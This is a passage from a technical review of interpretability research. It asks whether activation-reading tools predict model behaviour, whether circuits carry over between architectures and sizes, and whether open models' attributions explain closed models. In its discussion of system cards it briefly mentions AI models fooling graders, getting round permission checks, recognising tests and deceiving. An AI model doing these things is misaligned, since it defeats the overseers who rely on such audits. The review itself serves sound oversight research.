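Two other results make the gain in accuracy look less impressive. A simple program collected decision trees that fitted the ten examples and took a majority vote among them. Without access to the model's internals, it scored 77.1, 76.3 and 78.5 in the three conditions. The program had an advantage because it was designed for rules that are decision trees, but its scores still show that better reasoning from the examples can achieve most of what relevance patching did. The researchers also had a coding agent try to improve on the existing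 methods. After 78 experiments over about 25 hours, it had improved on relevance patching by only 1 or 2 points.

Pando is an artificial test on a small model, with every relevant fact labelled in the input. Zhong and colleagues argue that this makes the failures more worrying, because real audits are harder. But Pando didn't include activation oracles or NLAs, which produce the most readable claims about what a model is thinking.

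### Behaviours that nobody planted

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested both of those tools, along with SAEs, on behaviours in Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 8B that nobody had planted. Since nobody knows the true cause of such a behaviour in advance, they determined it by experiment.

For example, Gemma explained a short script and claimed that the function call randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, but the code returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 replies, and in 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The names had misled it, so a good explanation of the mistake should predict that changing them would help.

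A system called CHIVE finds such cases automatically:

1. It collects 30 replies from the model to each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the replies and flags unexpected behaviour.
3. An agent edits the prompt in various ways, usually 10 to 15, and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.
4. A judge checks whether these experiments support the agent's explanation.

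Karvonen and colleagues used the measured effects of the edits as the answer key, rather than the explanations, because many of the explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. Each test item is a claim that a certain edit would change the frequency of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers kept only clear cases, counting a claim as true if the edit had changed the frequency by 50 points or more and as false if it had changed it by 15 or less. After further checks, they had 1,294 claims about Gemma and 1,497 about Qwen.

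A second model, the predictor, then read the original transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs it could also call one of the tools up to five times. It was not allowed to alter the prompt or the activations, since that would have come close to running the experiment. The researchers measured its performance by AUROC, the chance that it gives a random true claim a higher probability than a random false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. These are the results for Gemma:

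| What the predictor had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No predictor did better with a tool than with the transcript, and Gemini did much worse with the NLA. No tool helped on Qwen either. More tool calls or readings from more tokens made no real difference, and Claude Fable 5 searched overnight for better prompts and settings but found none that helped.

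The NLA for Gemma was the one Anthropic released with Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' paper, so this directly tests a tool that an outside reviewer might download. The result is unlikely to reflect hostility towards the tools, because all four researchers helped invent activation oracles and three of them helped develop NLAs.

The predictor, Opus, did respond to the tools' output. It changed its yes-or-no answer on 8 to 16 percent of claims, depending on the tool, usually to say that the edit would have no effect. With the NLA, its accuracy rose from 74 to 81 percent on false claims but fell from 73 to 63 percent on true ones.

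In one case, a user asked about goals on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The NLA's descriptions were about listing famous streamers, and "xqc" is one. With these descriptions, the predictor predicted that changing the default would make no difference, but the change eliminated the behaviour. With the transcript alone, the predictor had correctly identified where the name came from.

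The NLA's descriptions almost always covered both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that the edit would change, but they hardly ever connected the two. Karvonen and colleagues found that the descriptions the predictor requested stated the causal link for only three of 479 true claims. Weaker hints appeared for 47 percent of true claims and 30 percent of false ones, so they contained some information. But adding them to the transcript-only prediction raised its AUROC by just 0.001, so the predictor could already get nearly all of that information from the transcript.

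This helps explain why the same kinds of tool do well on model organisms. If a model is hiding a secret word, that word may show up in its activations even when it appears nowhere in the conversation, so an investigator can look for whatever seems out of place. The cause of an ordinary mistake is usually already in the prompt, among hundreds of other words, so a tool would have to show which words mattered. Karvonen and colleagues don't know whether activations lack this information or whether current tools fail to extract it.

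### How far the null result reaches

Anthropic uses tools of this kind in its system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. In a post that accompanied the paper, Karvonen and colleagues write that their result neither validates nor invalidates this practice. They give several reasons for not extending the result directly to system cards:

- Most of the behaviours that CHIVE found are simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a short story. A more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have a clearer internal representation.
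- System cards often make claims about what a model knew or believed, whereas CHIVE tests claims about what would have changed its behaviour.
- An investigator can concentrate on unusually specific or surprising readings, which may be more informative than the average reading in the test.

Developers can't dismiss the tools' failure to help on CHIVE, because claims about a model's beliefs often suggest something about what caused its behavior. If a developer reports that a model believed its way around a permission check was legitimate, this reassures readers only if the model would have behaved differently had it believed otherwise. CHIVE tests claims of that form. It had to use cases where changing the prompt reveals the answer, but developers most need the tools where no such check exists. Failure on simple, checkable cases is a bad sign for the harder ones, though it doesn't prove that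 the tools fail there.

The result does not cover steering or any other method that changes activations. It also does not show how well an ideal predictor could do, because nobody knows how many of the edits' effects are predictable without running the experiment.

People often defend these tools as a source of hypotheses, which is close to Nanda's view of the J-lens. Karvonen and colleagues also tested this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had published four cases in which an NLA's output pointed to the cause of a puzzling behaviour, such as a Russian reply to an English prompt. Karvonen and colleagues described each behaviour, without its cause, to two older Claude models and asked for five possible explanations. In every case, the first three guesses included the cause from the NLA's output in at least six of ten attempts.

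The exercise covered only four cases, and the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes, which may have made guessing easier. Tools could still help scan thousands of transcripts for something odd, which is a different task from explaining a behaviour somebody has already noticed. But the exercise shows that a tool may contribute little to even a correct and interesting hypothesis.

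Most case studies in system cards don't include a comparison with someone who read only the transcript, so readers can't tell how much of the evidence came from the model's internals and how much from its words. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that future investigations report the two separately. They would also treat causal claims based on readings of activations as only suggestive, and confirm them where possible by changing the model's prompt or activations, until the tools do better on tests with known answers.

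## How far do internal mechanisms carry over between architectures and sizes?

The **universality hypothesis** is that neural networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and internal procedures, even when different people build them. A reviewer who tests Gemma in place of a closed model relies on some version of this hypothesis to expect that a method that works on one will also work on the other.

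The universality hypothesis also affects what research is worth doing. Trott quotes a 2020 argument by Chris Olah and colleagues about vision models. If universality were true in the strongest sense, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and look for the same entries in every new model. If it were mostly false, they would have to study a few important models one by one and hope that those models stopped changing every year. Olah and colleagues also allowed for a middle case, where some lessons carry over and researchers have to learn others from scratch. Most of the later evidence fits this case.

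### What counts as the same mechanism

Much of the evidence concerns attention heads, the components of a transformer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. A **circuit** is a set of heads and other components that together perform a task. The best-known example is the induction circuit, which continues repeated text. Suppose "Marie Curie" appears early in a document and the latest word is "Marie". One head has already recorded, at "Curie", that the previous token was "Marie". A second head, called an induction head, finds that record and raises the probability of "Curie".

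Even two models with the same design and training data have no reason to put this second head in the same slot, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Trott therefore proposes five ways in which a mechanism in one model can correspond to a mechanism in another:

| Axis | The two mechanisms correspond if |
|---|---|
| Function | they do the same job, wherever they are |
| Position | they are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth |
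| Development | they form at a similar point in training |
| Relation | they interact with other components in similar ways |
| Configuration | they occupy similar regions or shapes in the space of weights or activations |

Trott regards correspondence in function as the minimum. The other kinds of correspondence a reviewer needs depend on what they want to carry over. To choose a layer in Llama by copying the relative depth that worked in Claude, they need positions to correspond. The failed introspection rerun was based on that assumption and probably targeted the wrong layers. To apply a probe or steering vector from one model directly to another, they need configurations to correspond, which is a much stronger requirement.

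### Training the same model again

The easiest way to test whether a mechanism is universal is to train the same architecture on the same data several times, using a different random seed, and so different initial weights, each time. If the mechanism doesn't reappear across these models, it is unlikely to appear in another company's model.

Trott ran this test on Pythia, a family of open models built for research, using nine seeds at each of four sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. He looked for "1-back" heads, which attend to the token immediately before the current one. He gave each head *h* a score on each sentence of *n* tokens:

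*R*ₕ = (1 / (*n* − 1)) × Σ *A*ₕ(*i*, *i* − 1), summed from *i* = 2 to *n*

Here *A*ₕ(*i*, *j*) is the share of head *h*'s attention from token *i* that goes to token *j*. A head that always puts all its attention on the previous token scores 1. Trott calculated the scores at 16 points during training, on sentences from ten English stories.

In all four model sizes, 1-back attention rose sharply after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to the strongest head in every run accounted for 95 percent of the variation. In larger models, the rise was steeper and came slightly earlier, and the strongest heads scored higher.

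The position of the heads was less consistent. In the smallest model, they tended to appear in layer 3 with some seeds and layer 4 with others, and their depth varied even more between model sizes. Trott deliberately chose an easy case, since attending to the previous token is simple and useful to any language model. He also measured only where the heads attend, not whether they affect the model's output.

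Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared all the heads in a model instead of one kind. They trained 26 designs from scratch, the largest with 124 million parameters. They made 50 copies of each smaller design and 5 of each of the largest. For every head in one copy, they found the head in the same layer of another copy whose attention patterns were most similar, then averaged over the copies:

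stability of *h* = average over other copies of [ max over heads *h*′ in the same layer of similarity(*h*, *h*′) ]

The similarity between two heads is the cosine similarity of their attention patterns, averaged over a fixed set of prompts. In one eight-layer design, average stability was about 1.0 in layer 1 but 0.70 in layer 5. Heads in the middle layers were generally the least stable, and this drop in stability was larger in deeper models. In the later layers, the unstable heads also tended to be more important to the model's output than other heads in the same layer, so researchers can't dismiss them as noise.

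Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream was much more stable between copies than attention heads were. The tools that developers cite (SAEs, NLAs and the J-lens) read the residual stream, so a reviewer has more reason to expect them to carry over than to expect a map of individual heads to do so.

Two other results are less encouraging. Stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, and people routinely give deployed models thousands. Switching the training algorithm from Adam to AdamW, which shrinks the weights separately from the main update, made heads considerably more stable. Bali and colleagues point out that such a choice may barely affect a model's performance. Outsiders often don't know what choices a closed model's developer made, and they couldn't infer them from how well the model works.

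Retraining can also change the procedure a model learns. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes two models that started from different weights and learned qualitatively different circuits for modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks.

### Transformers and Mamba

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compares a transformer, Pythia-160M, with a Mamba model of similar size to test whether mechanisms carry over between architectures. Mamba has no attention heads and instead keeps a running state that it updates with each token. Both models used the same tokenizer and training dataset, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of architecture.

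Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 features on every layer of both models and ran a million tokens through them. For each Pythia feature *i*, they looked for the Mamba feature *j* whose activations rose and fell most nearly in step with it:

*ρ*ᵢ = max over *j* of correlation(*vᵢ*, *vⱼ*)

The vector *vᵢ* lists how strongly feature *i* was active on each token. A perfect match scores 1, but even good matches score lower, so Wang and colleagues also compared Pythia's features with those of a retrained Pythia and with those from a second set of SAEs trained on the original model.

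| Where they looked for the match | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| New SAEs on the same Pythia model | 0.806 |
| Pythia trained again from another seed | 0.725 |
| Mamba | 0.681 |
| Random features | Below 0.2 |

Retraining the SAEs on the same model left the average 0.194 short of a perfect match, and changing the architecture lowered it by only a further 0.044. A reviewer who finds different SAE features in Gemma and Llama should therefore first check how much two SAEs trained on Gemma differ.

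The average covers large differences between features. More than a quarter of Pythia's features had a nearly perfect match in Mamba, with a correlation above 0.95, but features that match this well usually respond to single tokens, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. Features for more abstract themes mostly had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Often both models had a feature for the same theme, but the two features responded most strongly to different examples of it. A feature for deception or for being in a test would presumably be abstract too, so a reviewer has less reason to expect a close match for it.

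Wang and colleagues also compared the induction circuits. Both models store each token together with the one before it, then look up the stored pair when the first token appears again. In the sequence A, B, …, A, the transformer combines A and B at B's position, while Mamba writes the information into its state one token later. On Trott's axes, the two circuits correspond in function but not exactly in position. Wang and colleagues describe this comparison as qualitative, and they don't know why Mamba has the delay.

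Smaller architectural differences can matter too. Many newer transformers use grouped-query attention, in which several attention heads share the same keys and values. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, studied three kinds of circuit in Pythia and Qwen2.5 and found them much more concentrated and stable with grouped-query attention than with standard attention at comparable sizes. The two families also had different training data, so this comparison alone can't prove that attention caused the difference. But it is a reason not to treat parameter count as the main measure of how similar a stand-in is to the target.

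### When the method carries over but the circuit does not

Researchers often study circuits with a task called indirect object identification. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Earlier research on GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model, mapped a circuit for this task in which several types of attention head each perform part of the computation.

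In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) looked for the same types of head in three models with about a billion active parameters. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are conventional transformers trained on different data. OLMoE is a **mixture-of-experts** model, which sends each token through only some of its subnetworks, so it uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for any one token.

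Xu applied the same procedure to each model:

1. Choose an attention pattern that might matter, such as looking at the previous token, and find the heads that show it most strongly.
2. Disable those heads by replacing their output with its average over many prompts, and measure the change in accuracy.
3. Disable the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers, to check that the effect is specific.

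The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. Name-mover heads attend to the correct name. S-inhibition heads attend to the repeated name, and in the original circuit they suppress it.

| Heads disabled | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name-mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

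A different type of head mattered most in each model. Disabling the previous-token heads almost destroyed the ability in Pythia but improved accuracy in the other two. Pythia also has heads that attend to the correct name, as name-movers do, but it performed slightly better when they were disabled. A researcher who identified them by their attention pattern alone would have wrongly concluded that they were responsible for the ability.

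Xu then added three more tasks, including one in which the model has to remember who lives in which city. No two of the 12 combinations of task and model were alike in both which type of head mattered most and how large its effect was. Xu concludes that the procedure for finding a circuit carries over between pipelines, but the specific circuit it identifies does not.

Xu's procedure gave usable causal evidence about each model, which supports a claim about the method. The circuit it found in Pythia is evidence only about Pythia, so a different circuit in Gemma would not show that a developer's circuit-finding method had failed. For the same reason, a developer can't cite a well-established circuit in an open model as evidence that its own model does the task in the same way.

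Xu's results may exaggerate the differences between the models, because accuracy records only whether the right name ranks first. When Xu disabled the S-inhibition heads in OLMoE, accuracy hardly changed, but the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names fell from 3.95 to 0.95. By that measure, S-inhibition heads matter in all three models, much as they do in the original circuit.

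The random controls also varied widely. With one random set of heads, the S-inhibition effect in OLMo looked infinitely more specific than chance, because disabling the random heads slightly improved accuracy. The effect was 4.8 times as large as the average control across ten random sets. Xu also found that GPT-2 small preferred the right name on only 57 percent of prompts. This is hard to reconcile with the well-known circuit for this ability in that model, though Xu's prompts may have been unusually difficult for it.

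The wording of prompts can change a circuit even within one model. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports tests on 32 variants of four tasks, made by changes such as adding a third person or switching to the passive voice. Circuits found on one variant often failed on another. In 7 of 136 pairs of variants, neither circuit explained the model's behaviour on the other variant's prompts. Xu avoided this problem by giving all three models the same prompts. A reviewer who writes new prompts for a stand-in model can't be sure whether a different circuit is due to the model or the prompts.

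*What, Where, and How* (2026) compared two code models and found circuitry for the same concepts in both, but the models processed those concepts at different depths and built up the circuits differently from layer to layer. This suggests that a circuit's function is more likely to carry over than its location or structure. Wang and colleagues found roughly the same for induction, where the function matched better than the details. With only two code models, the researchers couldn't tell whether the differences came from the training data, the architecture or the random starting weights.

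### From small models to large ones

Most stand-ins a university can afford to run are probably much smaller than the leading closed models, so reviewers also need to know what changes with size. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tracked the circuits for four simple tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, over 300 billion tokens of training. The tasks were indirect object identification, choosing "he" or "she", making verbs agree with their subjects, and completing a range of years with a later year.

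To find a circuit, Tigges and colleagues estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the task. They then searched for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80 percent of the model's performance. To check a set, they replaced the activations along all other connections with those from an altered prompt, such as the same sentence with Mary giving the drink. If the model still gave the original answer, the set was enough to explain that answer.

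The results were more consistent than Xu's. Name-mover heads formed after 2 to 8 billion tokens across model sizes, around when the models learned to identify indirect objects. Individual heads sometimes lost their role during training and others took over, but the overall procedure stayed the same. The procedure also tended to be similar in small and large models, although the larger ones used more components for it.

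One component of the Pythia circuit differed from the original circuit in GPT-2. "Copy suppression" heads, which make a model less likely to repeat a word, hurt performance in GPT-2 by suppressing the correct name but helped in Pythia by suppressing the wrong one. A reviewer who finds a familiar type of head therefore still has to test what it contributes to the task.

Tigges and colleagues count name-mover heads among the main contributors to the task in Pythia, while Xu found that Pythia 1B managed without them. Differences in method may explain part of this disagreement. Transformers can have backup components that take over when others fail, and Xu's results suggest some redundancy. Disabling the name-movers alone did no harm, but disabling them together with the S-inhibition heads lowered accuracy by 53 points, more than disabling the S-inhibition heads alone did. The drop in accuracy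 from disabling one group of heads can therefore understate what that group normally does.

The agreement across sizes also comes from favourable conditions. All the Pythia models had the same training data, and none had the post-training that turns a language model into an assistant. Tigges and colleagues chose tasks simple enough for small models, and larger models were barely better at them. Abilities that matter for safety claims, such as recognising a test or planning to deceive, may be absent from a 70-million-parameter model, so researchers may be unable to trace them up from that size.

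*Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) describes a learned mapping that uses the circuit in a small model to predict the circuit in a larger one. On six tasks in two model families, the predictions were often good, and sometimes better than those from a standard analysis of the larger model. They were worse for harder pairs of models. Checking a prediction still requires access to the larger model's internals.

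The models in these experiments were much smaller than deployed systems. Tigges and colleagues tested behaviour in models with up to 12 billion parameters, but mapped circuits only in models with up to 2.8 billion. Llama 3.1 405B is about 145 times the size of the largest model whose circuits they mapped. Outsiders can't calculate the gap for Anthropic's Opus models because they don't know how large those models are. The J-lens and introspection experiments described earlier included open models with about 400 billion parameters, but did not compare circuits between small and large models.

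One comparison at an intermediate size gave a mixed result. In 2023, Lieberum and colleagues tested whether circuits from small models also exist in Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model. According to Xu's summary, the models used different specific heads for the same task.

It is also unclear whether models should become more or less alike internally as they grow. In Trott's experiment, 1-back heads formed at more similar times in pairs of larger models. This fits the "platonic representation hypothesis", the idea that larger models trained on more data converge on similar internal representations. Bali and colleagues found that copies of deeper models differed more in their middle layers. These results are compatible because the first concerns when a simple head forms and the second concerns how well all heads match. But a reviewer can only guess whether either trend continues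 in a model hundreds of times larger.

### What one model has and another lacks

So far, the researchers have mostly started with a known mechanism and looked for it in other models. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, instead searched for what one model has and another lacks, without specifying in advance what it might be.

A **crosscoder** is an SAE for two models at once. It learns one dictionary of features from which it can rebuild both models' activations on the same text. Ordinary crosscoders tend to overlook differences, because a feature that helps to rebuild both models lowers the training error twice. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore divided the dictionary into features for model A only, features for model B only, and shared features. They trained it to minimise:

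‖*x*(A) − *r*(A-only and shared)‖² + ‖*x*(B) − *r*(B-only and shared)‖²

Here *x* is a model's activation, and *r* is that activation rebuilt from the features in brackets. The full formula also has an auxiliary term. An A-only feature can't help rebuild model B's activations, so training doesn't push it to become shared.

The researchers first compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B. One feature that appeared only in Qwen controlled how closely its answers followed the views of the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer when asked about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the feature produced something like propaganda, while suppressing it produced a more truthful answer. Qwen also had narrower features for official positions on Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending. In Llama, strengthening a feature for American exceptionalism turned a balanced answer into a claim of American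 superiority.

To check that these features were exclusive, Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a separate linear map from one model's activations to the other's. They used it to translate each feature, steered the second model with the translation, and had another AI model rate how similar the effects were. All of these political features received the highest exclusivity score. Steering Llama with the Qwen feature barely changed its alignment with the party's views, and steering Qwen with the Llama feature had no effect.

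The second comparison was between GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and a DeepSeek model. Both are reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. GPT-OSS had a feature that made it refuse requests for copyrighted material. When the researchers strengthened this feature, the model cited copyright in refusing to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. This feature is better evidence for the method than the political ones, because earlier work had led the researchers to expect those, but they hadn't known to look for this one.

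DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B also had a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, which the researchers count as a replication. But the model is built on Qwen3 8B, so the feature may have come from Qwen. This makes the result weaker evidence that separately trained Chinese models share such a feature.

Features like these often matter more to a safety reviewer than the ones all models share. Developers rarely base a safety argument on abilities that any competent language model needs, such as tracking the previous token. They make safety claims about what their model refuses, how it represents itself and how it behaves when it detects a test. These properties depend heavily on the developer's choice of data and post-training, so they are the most likely to differ in a stand-in. A reviewer who used Qwen to study refusals in GPT-OSS might find no copyright feature in Qwen, but that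 would not show whether GPT-OSS has one.

Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about where the exclusive features came from. They also set several limits on what "exclusive" means:

- Most of the features that the crosscoder labelled exclusive did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The researchers recommend the method for screening, with other tests to follow.
- Results varied between training runs. The broad Chinese Communist Party feature appeared every time, but the American exceptionalism feature appeared in only two of three runs with different seeds.
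- Exclusivity concerns how a model represents something. Llama may know perfectly well what alignment with the party would look like, but have no single direction in its activations that works as Qwen's does.

Before this study, Wang and colleagues had warned that a crosscoder may report two exclusive features when two models have features for the same abstract theme that respond most strongly to different examples. The linear map partly protects against this error because it doesn't use the crosscoder's dictionary. But a map that translates a shared feature badly would also make it look exclusive, and the study's researchers call the score a proxy.

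The same study found that some internal directions carry over once they are translated. Jiralerspong and Bricken took a steering vector for sycophancy from Llama, expressed it in terms of the shared features, and rebuilt it from the corresponding directions in Qwen. Steering Qwen with the rebuilt vector produced very similar flattery. They needed 100 million pairs of activations from the two models to learn the translation. An outside reviewer could repeat this with any two open models, but if the target is closed, its developer would have to supply the activations or train the crosscoder itself.

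## How closely do explanations from an open model match a closed model's behaviour?

Outsiders can compare which parts of a prompt a closed model's answer and an open model's answer depend on, though they can't compare the two models' activations. Some researchers already use open models to produce this simpler kind of explanation for closed ones. *RoPE-LIME* (2026) introduces a technique in which a closed model writes an answer and a smaller open model estimates how much each part of the input contributed to it.

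An open model's explanations can apply to a closed model only if both models rely on the same parts of the input. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues at Meta tested this in *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026). They deleted pieces of prompts, measured how the answers of open and closed models changed, and checked whether an open model's internals could predict the changes in another model.

### What an API reveals about the final layer

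Other programs use a closed model through an API, and some APIs return log-probabilities for the few most likely next tokens. The difference between two of these log-probabilities also measures the model's internal state.

Let *z* be a model's vector for the current position after the last layer, and *u*ₜ its fixed vector for token *t*. The token's score is *z·u*ₜ, and after softmax its log-probability is

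log *P*(*t*) = *z·u*ₜ − *C*, where *C* = log Σ exp(*z·u*ᵢ), summed over the whole vocabulary

An outsider who sees only the top few tokens can't calculate *C*. But *C* is the same for every token, so it cancels when the outsider subtracts one log-probability from another:

log *P*(true) − log *P*(false) = (*z·u*(true) − *C*) − (*z·u*(false) − *C*) = *z*·(*u*(true) − *u*(false))

The log-odds *ℓ* of "true" over "false" equals *z·v*, where *z* is the model's final representation and *v* is *u*(true) − *u*(false). This is the projection of *z* onto the direction that separates the two answers, multiplied by the fixed length of *v*. A linear probe's score has the same form. An outsider learns *z·v* but not *z* or *v*, so two very different internal states could produce the same number.

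In practice, Chlenski and colleagues added up the probabilities of nine spellings of each answer, such as "True" and "TRUE". This makes the equation approximate, but the result correlated highly with the single-token version.

### Removing a sentence from a prompt

Leave-one-out attribution, as Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define it, is the change in the likelihood of a model's response when a researcher removes one piece of the context. Chlenski and colleagues measured the change in log-odds:

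Δ*ℓ* = *ℓ*(full prompt) − *ℓ*(prompt without the piece)

Suppose a passage about a bridge includes the sentences "Cars have crossed it since 1998" and "Drivers pay a toll of four dollars". The question is whether cars can use the bridge. Here are invented probabilities of "true" and "false" for two models:

| What the model reads | Open model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Full passage | ln(0.90 / 0.09) = 2.30 | ln(0.96 / 0.03) = 3.47 |
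| Passage without the 1998 sentence | ln(0.40 / 0.55) = −0.32 | ln(0.95 / 0.04) = 3.17 |
| Passage without the toll sentence | ln(0.88 / 0.10) = 2.17 | ln(0.60 / 0.38) = 0.46 |

Both models answer "true" to the full question. The 1998 sentence has an attribution of 2.62 in the open model and 0.30 in the closed one, while the toll sentence has 0.13 in the open model and 3.01 in the closed one. A reviewer who used the open model to explain the closed model's answer would point to the wrong sentence.

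An attribution is also a projection. If the deletion changes the final vector from *z* to *z*′, and Δ*z* = *z* − *z*′, then

Δ*ℓ* = Δ*z*·*v* = ‖Δ*z*‖ ‖*v*‖ cos(Δ*z*, *v*)

The effect on the answer therefore depends on how far the deletion moves the final vector and how closely that movement aligns with *v*. A deletion can move the vector far in another direction without changing the answer.

### Four measures of agreement

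Chlenski and colleagues compared a stand-in *S* with a target *T* in four ways. In the table, *m* is an internal signal, such as the attention each sentence receives, the size of Δ*z*, or its alignment with *v*.

| Measure | Formula | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction fidelity | *r*²(*ℓ*(S), *ℓ*(T)) | The two models' log-odds on each prompt |
| Attribution fidelity | *r*²(Δ*ℓ*(S), Δ*ℓ*(T)) | The effect of each deletion on the two models |
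| Mechanistic fidelity | *r*²(*m*(S), *m*(T)) | The same internal signal in both models |
| Cross-level fidelity | *r*²(*m*(S), Δ*ℓ*(T)) | The stand-in's internal signal and the effect of each deletion on the target |

The squared correlation *r*² is the share of the variation in one list of numbers that a straight-line relationship with another list explains, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Differences in scale don't affect it, which is useful because log-odds exceed 30 in GPT-4.1 but stay below 10 in Llama 3.1 8B.

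Theory also supports using *r*². If a linear map could turn the stand-in's final vectors into the target's and match up their answer directions, the two models' attributions would be proportional and *r*² would be 1. A low *r*² therefore rules out an accurate map of this kind, although the models could still be similar in a looser sense.

Researchers can calculate the first two measures for any model whose API returns log-probabilities. Mechanistic fidelity requires the internals of both models, so Chlenski and colleagues could measure it only between open ones. Cross-level fidelity requires internals from only the stand-in, so it fits a reviewer's situation most closely of the four.

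### How well the models agreed

Chlenski and colleagues studied eleven models from four families. They ran five themselves: Llama 3.1 8B and four Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They used APIs for the other six: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and three larger Llama models. They counted all six as closed, but anyone can download the Llama models, so only half of their 30 open–closed pairs include a proprietary model.

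The main benchmark was BoolQ, a set of 3,270 true-or-false questions about Wikipedia passages. It yielded 27,516 deletions, each of a sentence or similar segment. In WinoGrande, a model chooses which of two options fills a blank. In ANLI, it decides whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. RACE is a multiple-choice reading test. The table gives the median over pairs of models.

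| Test | Predictions, all pairs | Attributions, all pairs | Predictions, open–closed | Attributions, open–closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, sentences | 0.718 | 0.451 | 0.669 | 0.404 |
| BoolQ, single words | 0.719 | 0.168 | 0.672 | 0.130 |
| WinoGrande | 0.224 | 0.152 | 0.198 | 0.128 |
| ANLI (three rounds) | 0.443–0.531 | 0.265–0.308 | 0.410–0.475 | 0.203–0.239 |
| RACE | 0.791 | 0.334 | 0.751 | 0.314 |

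ANLI and RACE have more than two possible answers, so their results come from a generalisation of *r*² that tends to give higher values. These results are also less reliable because the APIs returned only the 19 most likely tokens, which left up to 51 percent of a model's answer scores on ANLI missing. Chlenski and colleagues filled these gaps with a low estimate. On BoolQ they dropped the incomplete cases instead, which tended to remove the prompts where a closed model was most certain.

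For a typical pair of open and closed models on BoolQ, one model's attributions account for about 40 percent of the variation in the other's. At the level of single words, they account for 13 percent.

Choosing a stand-in from the target's family helped only a little. On BoolQ, median attribution fidelity was 0.489 within families and 0.439 across them. A shared developer is therefore a weak reason to expect matching explanations. However, the study did not include Gemma, and its only open–closed pairs within a family were Llama models.

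These scores measure how well findings transfer from Qwen to GPT-4o. Leave-one-out deletion works on GPT-4o without a stand-in, and Chlenski and colleagues used it that way to get the attributions they compared with Qwen's. A low score means that Qwen's attributions are a poor guide to GPT-4o's, not that the method fails on GPT-4o.

### Chance agreement and noise

Two models might agree without responding to what a sentence says. For example, deleting the question tends to move any model away from the answer it had given. To estimate this effect, Chlenski and colleagues shuffled one model's attributions among deletions that matched on the part of the prompt, the position within that part, the correct answer and the answer each model gave.

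After this shuffle, *r*² was still 0.175, more than a third of the observed 0.451, almost entirely because of deletions of the question. For sentences from the passage alone, *r*² was 0.017 after the shuffle, compared with an observed 0.404. The models' agreement about which evidence matters is therefore real, though far from complete.

Noise in the APIs could also have lowered the scores, because a closed model doesn't always return the same numbers for the same prompt. Chlenski and colleagues ran every model five more times and calculated the correlation *ρ* between runs. If the noise is independent, then

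attribution fidelity ≤ *ρ*(S) × *ρ*(T)

The pair GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had the lowest ceiling, at 0.953 × 0.958 = 0.913. Dividing each pair's score by its ceiling raised the median only from 0.451 to 0.455, so noise explains almost none of the disagreement. Noise also doesn't explain the low scores for single words, because those were just as low between the five open models, which return identical results every time.

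An explanation can also go out of date within months. Gemini gave identical results in all five repeat runs, but these correlated at only 0.925 with results from about two months earlier. Chlenski and colleagues attribute the difference to changes in the model Google was serving.

### Why similar attention is misleading

Attention patterns agreed much better than attributions did. For each part of the prompt, Chlenski and colleagues averaged the attention from the final position over all heads and layers. The median *r*² between open models was 0.904. Someone who compared only these patterns might conclude that the models process the passage in much the same way.

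Chlenski and colleagues found that an open model's attention accounted for only 0.2 percent of the variation in another model's attributions. This comparison puts attention at a slight disadvantage, because attention is never negative, whereas a sentence's effect on an answer can be positive or negative. When they predicted only the size of each effect, attention accounted for about 20 percent of the variation. Part of that came from the question, which receives the most attention and has the largest effect. For passage sentences alone, the figure was 14 percent, or 11 percent after they controlled for sentence length.

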